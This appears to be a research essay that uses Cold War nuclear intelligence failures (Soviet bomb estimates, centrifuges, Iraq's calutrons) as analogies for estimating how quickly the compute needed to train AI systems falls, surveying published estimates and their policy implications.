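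That much calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts took it as a sign that the Soviets were building two large reactors to make plutonium, the explosive material for a bomb. But two such reactors would need more uranium than the analysts thought the Soviets had, so they concluded that the programme must be going badly. They could equally have concluded that their estimate of the reserves was too low.

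The Western estimate of the Soviet uranium supply was too low. Steury reports that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains, and that Western analysts had no direct evidence of them. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, adds that low-grade ore is adequate but takes longer to refine. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, did not fully understand this.

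Ore from occupied Germany and Czechoslovakia mattered even more. In a State Department note on the July 1949 estimate, Gordon Arneson put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, more than three-quarters of it from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The Soviets had probably accumulated 1,325 tons, compared with the 514 tons analysts had estimated two years earlier. That oxide contains about 1,100 tons of metal, nearly half the total from which the analysts calculated the Soviet stockpile for 1957. The analysts' own figures therefore imply that ore limited the number of bombs the Soviets could build much more than the date of their first one.

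The analysts nevertheless kept their estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. When they learned in 1948 that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than they had thought, they raised only the number of bombs they expected by 1955. In 1949 they counted the ore from Saxony but expected the mines there to be empty in about a year.

They also misjudged the type of reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually graphite or heavy water. Arneson described definite proof of a large heavy-water programme, which could not have produced a bomb before mid-1951. Nobody had heard even a rumour of sufficiently pure graphite, though the analysts did not rule it out. There were also signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, which would be useless without a reactor to supply it. The analysts allowed for this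 in their earliest date, but Arneson suggested that the analysts might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets, like the Americans, had built the plant before it had any fuel to process. A graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, made the plutonium for the first test. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written that October, worked backwards from the explosion and concluded that a reactor must have been running for about a year.

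### What the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, gave the Soviets important information about its design and technical specifications, according to the Nuclear Museum. His spying became known only in 1950. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

Without that saving, the first test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. This is within the range Hillenkoetter gave Truman, but still about two to three years before his most probable date. Espionage therefore accounts for between a quarter and a half of the error. The CIA's estimators made no allowance for it, and as late as July 1950 they believed the Soviets had not benefited from penetrating the American project.

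A stolen design leaves no trace in a country's mines or railway traffic, much as distillation might leave none in the training compute that an AI developer reports. Some of the Soviet advantage came from public information, since the American government had published an official history of its project in 1945 and Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work.

### Too many agencies

American atomic intelligence had done well a few years earlier, so this is a rare case where a failure can be compared with a success. During the war, Groves controlled the collection and analysis of intelligence on the German bomb project. By late 1944 his staff had correctly concluded that Germany would not have a bomb before the war ended, although American scientists and officials had thought the Germans were ahead.

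That arrangement ended after the war. Houghton describes a dispute that began in 1946 over whether Groves's remaining intelligence staff should go to the new Atomic Energy Commission or to the organisation that became the CIA. The CIA's predecessor got the staff in 1947, but under the compromise the Commission could search their files and keep the information on uranium deposits. The people who would estimate Soviet progress on the bomb from uranium supplies gave up some of their uranium files. By the end of that year the Commission had its own intelligence division, which withheld material even when the CIA asked for it.

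A joint committee of the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the State Department and the armed services took over the estimates in late 1947, but it repeated the old dates. The head of the CIA's scientific branch resigned in October 1948, partly in frustration at how little authority he had. By Steury's count, the CIA's main estimating office wrote about eighty estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. The office was busy with Berlin and the Italian elections.

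Reorganisation alone would probably not have repeated the wartime success. Groves's teams could question scientists and read captured papers because Allied armies were overrunning Europe, but nobody could do that in the Urals.

### How the Air Force found out

Lewis Strauss, an early member of the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that nobody would notice a Soviet test. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, recounts that he asked about this a week after his appointment and learned that the United States had no means of detecting one from a distance. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting tests. By the spring of 1949 its aircraft routinely carried filters to catch the radioactive debris that an open-air explosion releases into the wind.

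On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet test, a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a radioactive filter. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. In the CIA's *Report of Surveillance* (1949), dated 9 September, Hillenkoetter listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one possible cause, along with a volcano, gases from an American plutonium plant and an accident at a Soviet one. Volcanic activity had occurred in northern Japan on 2 September.

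Chemical analysis in laboratories showed that the debris came from a plutonium bomb that had exploded in the last days of August. The US Navy found more of the debris in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington, and British aircraft, alerted by the Americans, also detected it. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier, the CIA's estimating office had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

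Air sampling requires no assumptions about ore, industry or Soviet talent. It can't warn of a test beforehand, but it let American officials learn of this one in less than four weeks. Soviet leaders had meant to keep the test secret, and without air sampling American officials might have kept planning for a first Soviet bomb in 1953.

### Was the estimate unreasonable at the time?

Historians disagree about how much to blame the analysts. Houghton argues that earlier writers excused them too readily by treating Soviet secrecy as impenetrable, and points to American scientists who had judged the Soviets better. In June 1945 a committee chaired by the physicist James Franck told the Secretary of War that the Soviets would need three or four years at most. That September, 300 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, warned against using the American timetable as a guide,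 because other countries now knew that a bomb was feasible. Many of these scientists had known Soviet colleagues before the war. Published research was also available as evidence. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, RAND researchers found that Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 showed nuclear physics as advanced as any other country's.

Steury is more forgiving, noting that the analysts stated their assumptions, attached heavy caveats, and had other crises to deal with. But Steury too finds it incredible, in retrospect, that they paid so little attention to the calcium. Burr accepts that Soviet security made accurate estimates difficult, but criticises the estimators for neglecting what the CIA's own agents had found.

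The scientists' success is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks. Forecasts in 1945 ranged from three years to the fifteen or twenty that Groves gave Congress, so at least one was likely to be about right. Officials also had some reason to discount scientists who were campaigning for international control of atomic energy. The analysts' failure to give the calcium evidence more weight is harder to excuse, because that evidence was specific, well corroborated and already in their hands. Officials in Washington could not have been expected to predict August 1949 exactly, but by that summer they had good grounds for moving their most probable date earlier than 1953.

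Of the seven explanations, fixed expectations fit this case best. The analysts settled on 1950 to 1953 when they knew almost nothing, like the people in Heuer's experiment who guessed at the blurriest photograph. They later explained away the calcium and gave too little weight to the plutonium plant. Uranium reserves were also a wrong indicator, but the analysts had a better one in the calcium and overruled it, so the choice of indicator was the lesser fault. Concealment contributed a good deal by hiding the graphite reactor, the mines in the Urals and the spying, although the mistaken ore figures came from prewar geology, not Soviet deception. Divided information made the work slower and poorer, but it cannot explain the main error, because the calcium and the ore figures appeared in the same report. Noise fits badly because the analysts had too little evidence. There is no sign of reluctance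 to warn, and Arneson noted that the military planners who used the estimates preferred to assume quick Soviet progress. Warning without response does not fit the official estimates, which gave the wrong date, but it partly describes the scientists' warnings, which reached the Secretary of War and Congress without changing those estimates.

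## Cheaper routes to enriched uranium: the gas centrifuge and Iraq's calutrons

The Soviet Union made its first bomb from plutonium, but a state can also use enriched uranium, which became much easier to produce after 1945. American officials recognised by 1960 that a new machine, the gas centrifuge, would let small countries enrich uranium. A year later, a report from Oak Ridge, the American enrichment centre in Tennessee, dismissed an older machine, the calutron, but Iraq later built calutrons in secret.

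### Why enrichment was hard

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but chemically almost identical. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by separating atoms that differ in mass by about 1 per cent. Most power reactors use modestly enriched uranium, but practical warheads need at least 80 per cent uranium-235, according to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing the weapons material, whether uranium or plutonium, the most difficult step in building a bomb.

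The early industrial method was gaseous diffusion. Operators turn uranium into a gas and pump it through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Each barrier raises the share of uranium-235 only a little, so the plant must repeat the step thousands of times, and the pumps use a lot of power. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

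A centrifuge spins the same gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. It separates far more in one step and uses much less power. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, compares the Oak Ridge plant with a centrifuge plant that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build by the 1960s. The centrifuge plant would fit into a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and make enough uranium each year for one bomb. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces the passage.

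### The warning of 1960

The wartime American project gave up on centrifuges because the trial machines kept breaking down. Captured scientists in the Soviet Union, including the Austrian Gernot Zippe, began to solve the problem with a smaller, simpler machine. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) traces how the news reached Washington. A returning prisoner described the Soviet work to the CIA in 1955, but also passed on a colleague's opinion that nobody could expect to use centrifuges on an industrial scale. Zippe briefed the Atomic Energy Commission in 1957 and began rebuilding the machine at the University of Virginia in 1958.

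In February 1960 the Commission's research director told officials from the CIA, the White House and the State and Defense Departments that about twenty countries could master the technology. That month Levin, Hatch and Von Halle (1960), in *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, estimated how long different kinds of countries would need to make a first weapon with a small, hidden centrifuge plant. Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge, employed all three and revised the figures in 1964.

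| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industry, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Limited industry, such as Brazil or Israel | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8 years, with foreign advisers and equipment | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

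Levin and colleagues also estimated that a country with little industry would have to spend about $62 million on a plant using existing machines, but only $12 million on one using a better design they expected within three years. The plant would need a few megawatts of power at most, while gaseous diffusion plants needed hundreds or thousands.

In their covering letter, they said they had no special skill at estimating what other countries would need from what the United States needed, and they knew of nobody who had run even two centrifuges connected together. The Commission then paid Union Carbide to try. According to Kemp, quoted by the National Security Archive, a team of no more than fifteen people had a connected set working within fifteen months. Even so, the 1964 estimates of how long other countries would need were longer than the 1960 ones, except for advanced countries that knew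 what the Americans had learned, for which the estimate was still five years. By the company's figures, secrecy would delay an advanced country by about three years and a middling one by about two.

### Secrecy and export controls

The United States had already tried to keep centrifuges from spreading. In 1954, at US urging, the authorities in occupied West Germany refused to let a German firm sell three small centrifuges to Brazil. Brazil obtained them a few years later, once the Germans could decide for themselves. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes a larger effort that began in 1960, when Secretary of State Christian Herter and the Commission's chairman, John McCone, asked the West Germans, the Dutch and the British to classify new centrifuge research and control exports.

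The Germans worried that secrecy would make their neighbours suspect a weapons programme. The British pointed out that a country might already be able to use published work to make uranium for weapons, though not economically. All three governments agreed to secrecy anyway, with the Dutch agreeing last, in early 1961. By then someone had leaked the talks, which made the centrifuge better known. In October 1960 one American newspaper ran the front-page headline "Cheaper A-Bomb Process is Threat to Arms Control".

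McCone did not expect the secret to last. He told a congressional committee that controlling it "might be an almost entirely impossible thing" but was worth trying, and he told Herter that controls would work only for a while. They worked for about fifteen years, until A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs in the mid-1970s from Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium. Pakistan, which the 1964 study had listed among countries with little industry, used the designs to build a secret plant. Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

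### Can supply controls stop a simple machine?

Kemp argues that theft was never the main problem. Export controls can stop only what a country has to import, and Kemp concludes that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. Kemp bases this on a history of about twenty national programmes and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools became more capable than centrifuges required. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, but most of them never built a bomb, so Kemp thinks governments should address the fears and ambitions that make states want one.

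However, the states that caused the most alarm had outside help building their machines. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* lists Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as countries that could not build them alone and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that these purchases slowed them down. The plans Khan stole were incomplete, described a complicated model that Urenco had already abandoned, and lacked its designers' practical knowledge. Buying parts also exposed the buyers to detection. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory to the ship on which it was intercepted.

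Montgomery cites Kemp's own estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed the simpler type themselves took two on average. This supports Montgomery's claim that the black market was a poor shortcut. It also helps Kemp, because it suggests that a capable state would do better to avoid the market, leaving no purchases to block or trace, a difficulty that export controls on AI chips also raise. However, the two groups of countries are not really comparable. Those that succeeded on their own included Italy and Sweden, while the states that went to Khan may have done so because they doubted their own engineers.

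Cost estimates also differ. Kemp puts the price of a small plant in 2014 at as little as $20 million, while Acton thinks developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars. Both may be right, because a state must pay for years of failed prototypes before it can build a working plant.

Acton counts fourteen states that operate enrichment plants, fewer than the twenty that the Commission thought capable of building centrifuges in 1960. So the warning was right about ability, but many states that could have enriched uranium chose not to. Controls probably delayed the states that needed to buy from abroad. It is unclear how much of the other states' restraint they explain, because the count would be the same if those states simply had no interest in enrichment.

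### The method that Oak Ridge dismissed

In April 1961 A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge, reviewed how inspectors might find hidden enrichment plants under a disarmament agreement. According to Burr, Cameron rated the chances of finding a concealed centrifuge plant as very poor. In the same report, he briefly considered electromagnetic separation and called it "not appealing enough to be seriously considered" as a way to make uranium for weapons with the technology of the day.

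Electromagnetic separation gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends their paths. Lighter atoms turn more tightly, so the two forms of uranium land in different places and operators can collect them separately. According to the K-25 History Center, the machine is called a calutron, from "California University cyclotron", because it grew out of the particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented there. Calutrons at Oak Ridge helped to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. But each machine handles only a thin beam of atoms, collects very little, and needs a lot of power and constant attention. After the war the United States relied on gaseous diffusion instead.

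Cameron had good reason to think calutrons obsolete for a country that wanted to enrich a lot of uranium cheaply. But Iraq in the 1980s wanted only enough for a few bombs and had oil money to spend. Israel had bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and centrifuges were hard to obtain. Calutrons were inefficient, but Iraq could get the knowledge and parts to build them. The Americans had published much of what they learned from their wartime machines, and Iraq could buy equipment abroad. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, exporting countries had no controls on items for electromagnetic separation and did little to check who would use them.

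The programme became known after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to declare its nuclear materials and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq's first declarations left out the calutrons, but a defector told American officials about them. In late June inspectors arrived at a military site near Fallujah, and Iraqi guards kept them out while trucks carrying calutron parts drove off. The inspectors followed and photographed the trucks, although Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in early July.

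Iraq designed its main plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to hold about ninety calutrons, and was building a second plant further north. Only eight machines had been running at Tarmiya before the war. The program had produced about a kilogram of enriched uranium, all of it well below weapons grade.

Tarmiya was a large industrial site with a heavy electricity supply, and the American-led coalition bombed it during the war without knowing what it was for. IAEA inspectors had also regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, where some of the calutron work took place, but they came to check the material that Iraq had declared. As Acton explains, the agency's safeguards consisted for decades almost entirely of such accounting, which compares recorded quantities of uranium and plutonium with what is there. The accounts could balance even while Iraq enriched uranium it had never declared.

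The overlooked method was therefore much easier to see than the one that had worried Washington. Cameron was partly right to have a low opinion of it, since Iraq had spent most of a decade on calutrons without making enough material for a bomb. Kemp suspects that Iraq's political and bureaucratic institutions may have held it back. The mistake was to infer that no state would try. Montgomery notes that governments strengthened export controls after the discovery, but Iraq had already made its purchases by then.

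### The Nth Country Experiment

Iraq had used published physics to get some way towards weapons material, and an American laboratory had already tested how far published physics could help someone design the weapon itself. In the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear test, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* reports that the laboratory hired three young physicists, fresh out of school, who knew nothing about weapons design. They could use only public sources, and one participant called the experiment "truly a do-it-yourself project". In three years they produced a design for what the laboratory judged a "credible nuclear weapon", according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment*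 (2025).

The result weakened the case for relying on the secrecy of bomb designs. But the three were trained physicists with years to spend on the problem, so it did not show that an amateur could design a bomb. They also had help that a real newcomer would lack. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test in writing, and laboratory staff told them how it would have turned out. Because their design stayed on paper, they never had to make any enriched uranium or plutonium, or acquire the practical skill that Montgomery says people can learn only by doing the work.

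Even so, the experiment was a better guide to a newcomer's ability than an expert's opinion, because people had tried the task under constraints like a newcomer's. Union Carbide's fifteen-person team had done much the same for the centrifuge. Cameron, however, judged calutrons by comparing them with methods that Iraq could not easily get.

Fixed expectations best explain why governments missed Iraq's calutrons. Cameron ranked the methods as an American producer would, which is mirror imaging, and later analysts had little reason to look for a method that experts had written off. The evidence is weaker than in the Soviet case, because a judgment from 1961 cannot show what analysts believed in the 1980s. Inspectors also relied on a wrong indicator, since accounts of declared material could not reveal undeclared work. Concealment greatly affected when the calutrons were discovered, but it does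 not explain why governments left calutron equipment off their export lists when the method was public. There is no good evidence here of noise, divided information or reluctance to warn. Neither machine is a case of warning without response. Nobody issued a clear warning about calutrons, and the officials whom the Commission warned about centrifuges acted within months, though they expected their measures to become less effective over time.

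## Estimating how fast AI training gets cheaper

The engineers who studied centrifuges in 1960 could tell officials roughly how many years each kind of country would need to build a nuclear bomb. A similar estimate for an AI ability depends on g, the factor by which the training compute needed for that ability falls each year. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found that the error bars on published estimates of g ranged from about 1.1 to 300. A developer with a tenth of the necessary compute would have to wait about 24 years if g were 1.1, but only about five months if it were 300.

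Measuring directly how fast training gets cheaper would require a huge model trained years ago with the methods of the time, and nobody trained one. Researchers instead estimate the rate from existing models. For each model, they need the training compute, the release date and a measure of ability that stays useful for years. Companies often don't disclose their compute figures, and most tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right.

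### Fitting a formula to many models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured ability by perplexity, which records how badly a model predicts each next word of a text. The texts came from Wikipedia and an older standard collection, the Penn Treebank. They began with an existing formula for a model's prediction error:

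L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Larger models and more text shrink the last two terms. To represent progress, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the release date, so that a newer model performs like a larger, older one trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

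"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tests about ninety versions of the formula. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halves every 8.4 months. That makes g, the factor by which the required compute falls each year, about 2.7, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.3. People usually round g to 3.

The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions or reason through problems. Budgets grew as methods improved during those years, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Over nine years the trend implies a 22,000-fold saving, but Ho and colleagues found no saving as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

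Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more damaging problem. The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year, but some have better methods, and laboratories decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the best laboratories use less data, the fitted formula will understate the value of data and overstate yearly progress. Experiments that hold methods fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study. Taken at face value, this gap means that the study overstated the growth rate ninefold, and correcting it would reduce g from 2.7 to about 1.1.

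Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the laboratories with the best methods use the most data. In a review, Ho nevertheless calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

A later statistical estimate uses a much broader measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

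C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute improves performance, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same performance falls by a factor of g = e^(Δb/k). The estimates of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k make g about 6.

The weak point is k, because estimating it requires models of different sizes built to the same recipe. Only three such families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family alone implies a g of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family a g of 20. Allowing for this uncertainty, the range for g is 1 to 50.

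### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He took a fixed test score and found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, shows how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell.

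Scher repeated this for a series of scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average of the slopes was a factor of 57 a year, which the title rounds to 60. But the weights were subjective, and the median slope was only a factor of 16 a year. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

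Each line passes through only a handful of models, so one unusual model can greatly change its slope. At one score, the slope was 30,000 times a year. That line began with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, according to available estimates. Training methods had not improved that much in a week. The line stayed very steep when Scher removed Grok 3. In a similar example from Ho, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. Compounded over 12 months, that fivefold gain would be 5^12, or 244 million times a year.

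Developers may also train their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and Scher scored them at their highest effort, so part of the apparent saving in training is offset by the extra compute needed each time someone uses the model.

After reviewing both methods and allowing for post-training, Ho's best guess was that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year. The 80 per cent interval ran from 2 to 50, and Ho added that the estimate might change from day to day. There is stronger evidence that the rate is at least several-fold a year than for any single number. Different approaches support this, as does a direct comparison between two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge after using the same amount of training compute, which implies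 a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year.

### Savings that grow with the size of the run

If training methods became 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain a gain that large.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models, of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, with and without the main inventions of the period to measure how much compute those inventions saved. Together the inventions cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7. Including published figures for other improvements brought the total to less than 100, far below the 22,000 the 2024 study implied.

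They argue that most of the missing savings come from two changes that help large runs more than small ones. The more important was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a correction published in 2022 to how developers divided compute between making a model larger and giving it more text.

This argument depends on a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the experiments in the paper's first version used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and those with the LSTM used less than 10^17. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOP gave a saving of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23 times a year. The revised version extends them only to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which gives a saving of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that saving comes from the two changes. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change these totals considerably.

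If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the rate of efficiency improvement, g, varies widely between developers. Companies that kept enlarging their training runs became thousands of times more efficient, while a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP may have gained only a factor of 20 in a decade, less than the improvement in chips. The measured rate also depends on the baseline model. In one of their examples, a series of increasingly large modern models gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary transformers.

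*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. But it suggests that developers who could not get more compute might look for methods that suit small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent.

### How much comes from better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with different training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress left after accounting for compute comes from better data, including examples that developers pay experts to write. Millidge therefore thinks forecasters mislead themselves when they label all of this remaining progress "algorithmic".

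Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with combinations of training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is much less than the 44-fold reduction one would get by multiplying the two separate gains.

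These runs were tiny and the tests fairly easy. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can make use of poorer text. They also did not study text generated by other models. Their result is good evidence that data matters a lot at small scale, but weaker evidence that it does for frontier models.

A rough breakdown of one example supports the same conclusion. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, reports that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that a small project called nanochat later matched the model for $73. Its author guesses that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the machines and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or a little under 2 times a year.

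Gains from data can spread unevenly. Anyone can download a public dataset, so a small developer benefits as soon as a better one appears. But when a company buys examples from experts, only that company benefits, unless others distil its model.

### Catching up and leading

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing progress at the frontier with catching up. Progress at the frontier is how much the leaders gain from better methods, beyond what they gain from extra compute. Catching up is how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability falls after a leader first reaches it.

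*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a single test, MMLU-Pro. At the frontier, 80 to 90 per cent of performance came from more compute, which had grown nearly 5,000-fold. Methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient, or about 3.5 times a year.

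By contrast, the least compute used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small ones. Averaged over the full two and a half years, these declines are nearly 5-fold and about 36-fold a year. The same dataset can therefore support an annual rate near 3-fold or one in the dozens, depending on whether researchers average over the field or follow the models that used the least compute. Those models may be unusual, though. Even two models from the same company can differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

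Small models show large savings in the MMLU-Pro comparison, while Gundlach and colleagues found the smallest gains in small runs. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predicted text while keeping the data the same. The small models in the MMLU-Pro comparison could benefit from better data and from the outputs of larger models.

Catching up matters more for diffusion, and a distilled model counts as much as any other in catching up. The 2025 statistical estimate left out distilled models to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute. That makes sense in a study of the frontier, but it excludes the kind of model a follower is especially likely to build.

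Suppose an actor can afford one thirtieth of the compute that an ability needs today. With a fixed budget, the wait is ln(30)/ln(g) years. If the compute the actor can afford also grows by a factor of s each year, the wait falls to ln(30)/(ln(g) + ln(s)) years. The last column of the table assumes that this compute doubles each year (s = 2).

| Yearly gain, g | Basis for the figure | Wait with a fixed budget | Wait if affordable compute doubles each year |
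|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bottom of the 80% interval in Epoch AI's review | 4.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 | Best guess in Epoch AI's review | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 60 | Weighted average from MIRI, rounded | 10 months | 9 months |

If the actor's budget is fixed, a government that needs two years to prepare will finish a year early if g is 3 and six months late if g is 10. If the actor's compute doubles every year, the government will finish slightly late even if g is 3.

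Well-funded followers have done better than the fixed-budget formula suggests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January. Closing a tenfold gap in four months on a fixed budget would require a g of 1,000. This figure is unreliable as an estimate of g because a company's total spending differs from the compute behind one model, and the best open-weight models may come from companies richer than MiniMax and Zhipu. But it is a reason to treat the waits in the table as too long for companies with growing budgets and access to stronger models.

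### The figures that reached policymakers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February for a government audience, gave a rate of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the original confidence interval in the 2024 study it cited, by Ho and colleagues. The same month, Ho's review gave a best guess of 10 times a year and listed a wider interval for the 2024 estimate, 1.5 to 64, calculated with updated data. The report therefore cited the study's range accurately but gave readers little idea of how uncertain the rate had become.

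Some later papers used much wider ranges. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites estimates of a factor of 3 to 60 per year. It warns that a dangerous model might eventually need so little compute that developers could train it on small clusters nobody monitors. This would also undermine legal limits based on compute.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still builds its baseline from lower rates, about 2.5 to 3.2 times a year. One reason is that the price of using open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, has fallen at about the same rate as the compute needed for pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this kind of agreement is misleading, because running a model gets cheaper mainly through distillation, which has little to do with better training algorithms.

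A low estimate of algorithmic progress can distort a forecast by years. Ajeya Cotra's influential forecast of when AI would match human abilities originally had a median of about 2050. Epoch AI cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had reasonably lowered the assumed rate because researchers may improve fastest on the tests they choose to measure. Whether DeepSeek's models of early 2025 were ahead of the trend also depends on the rate used.

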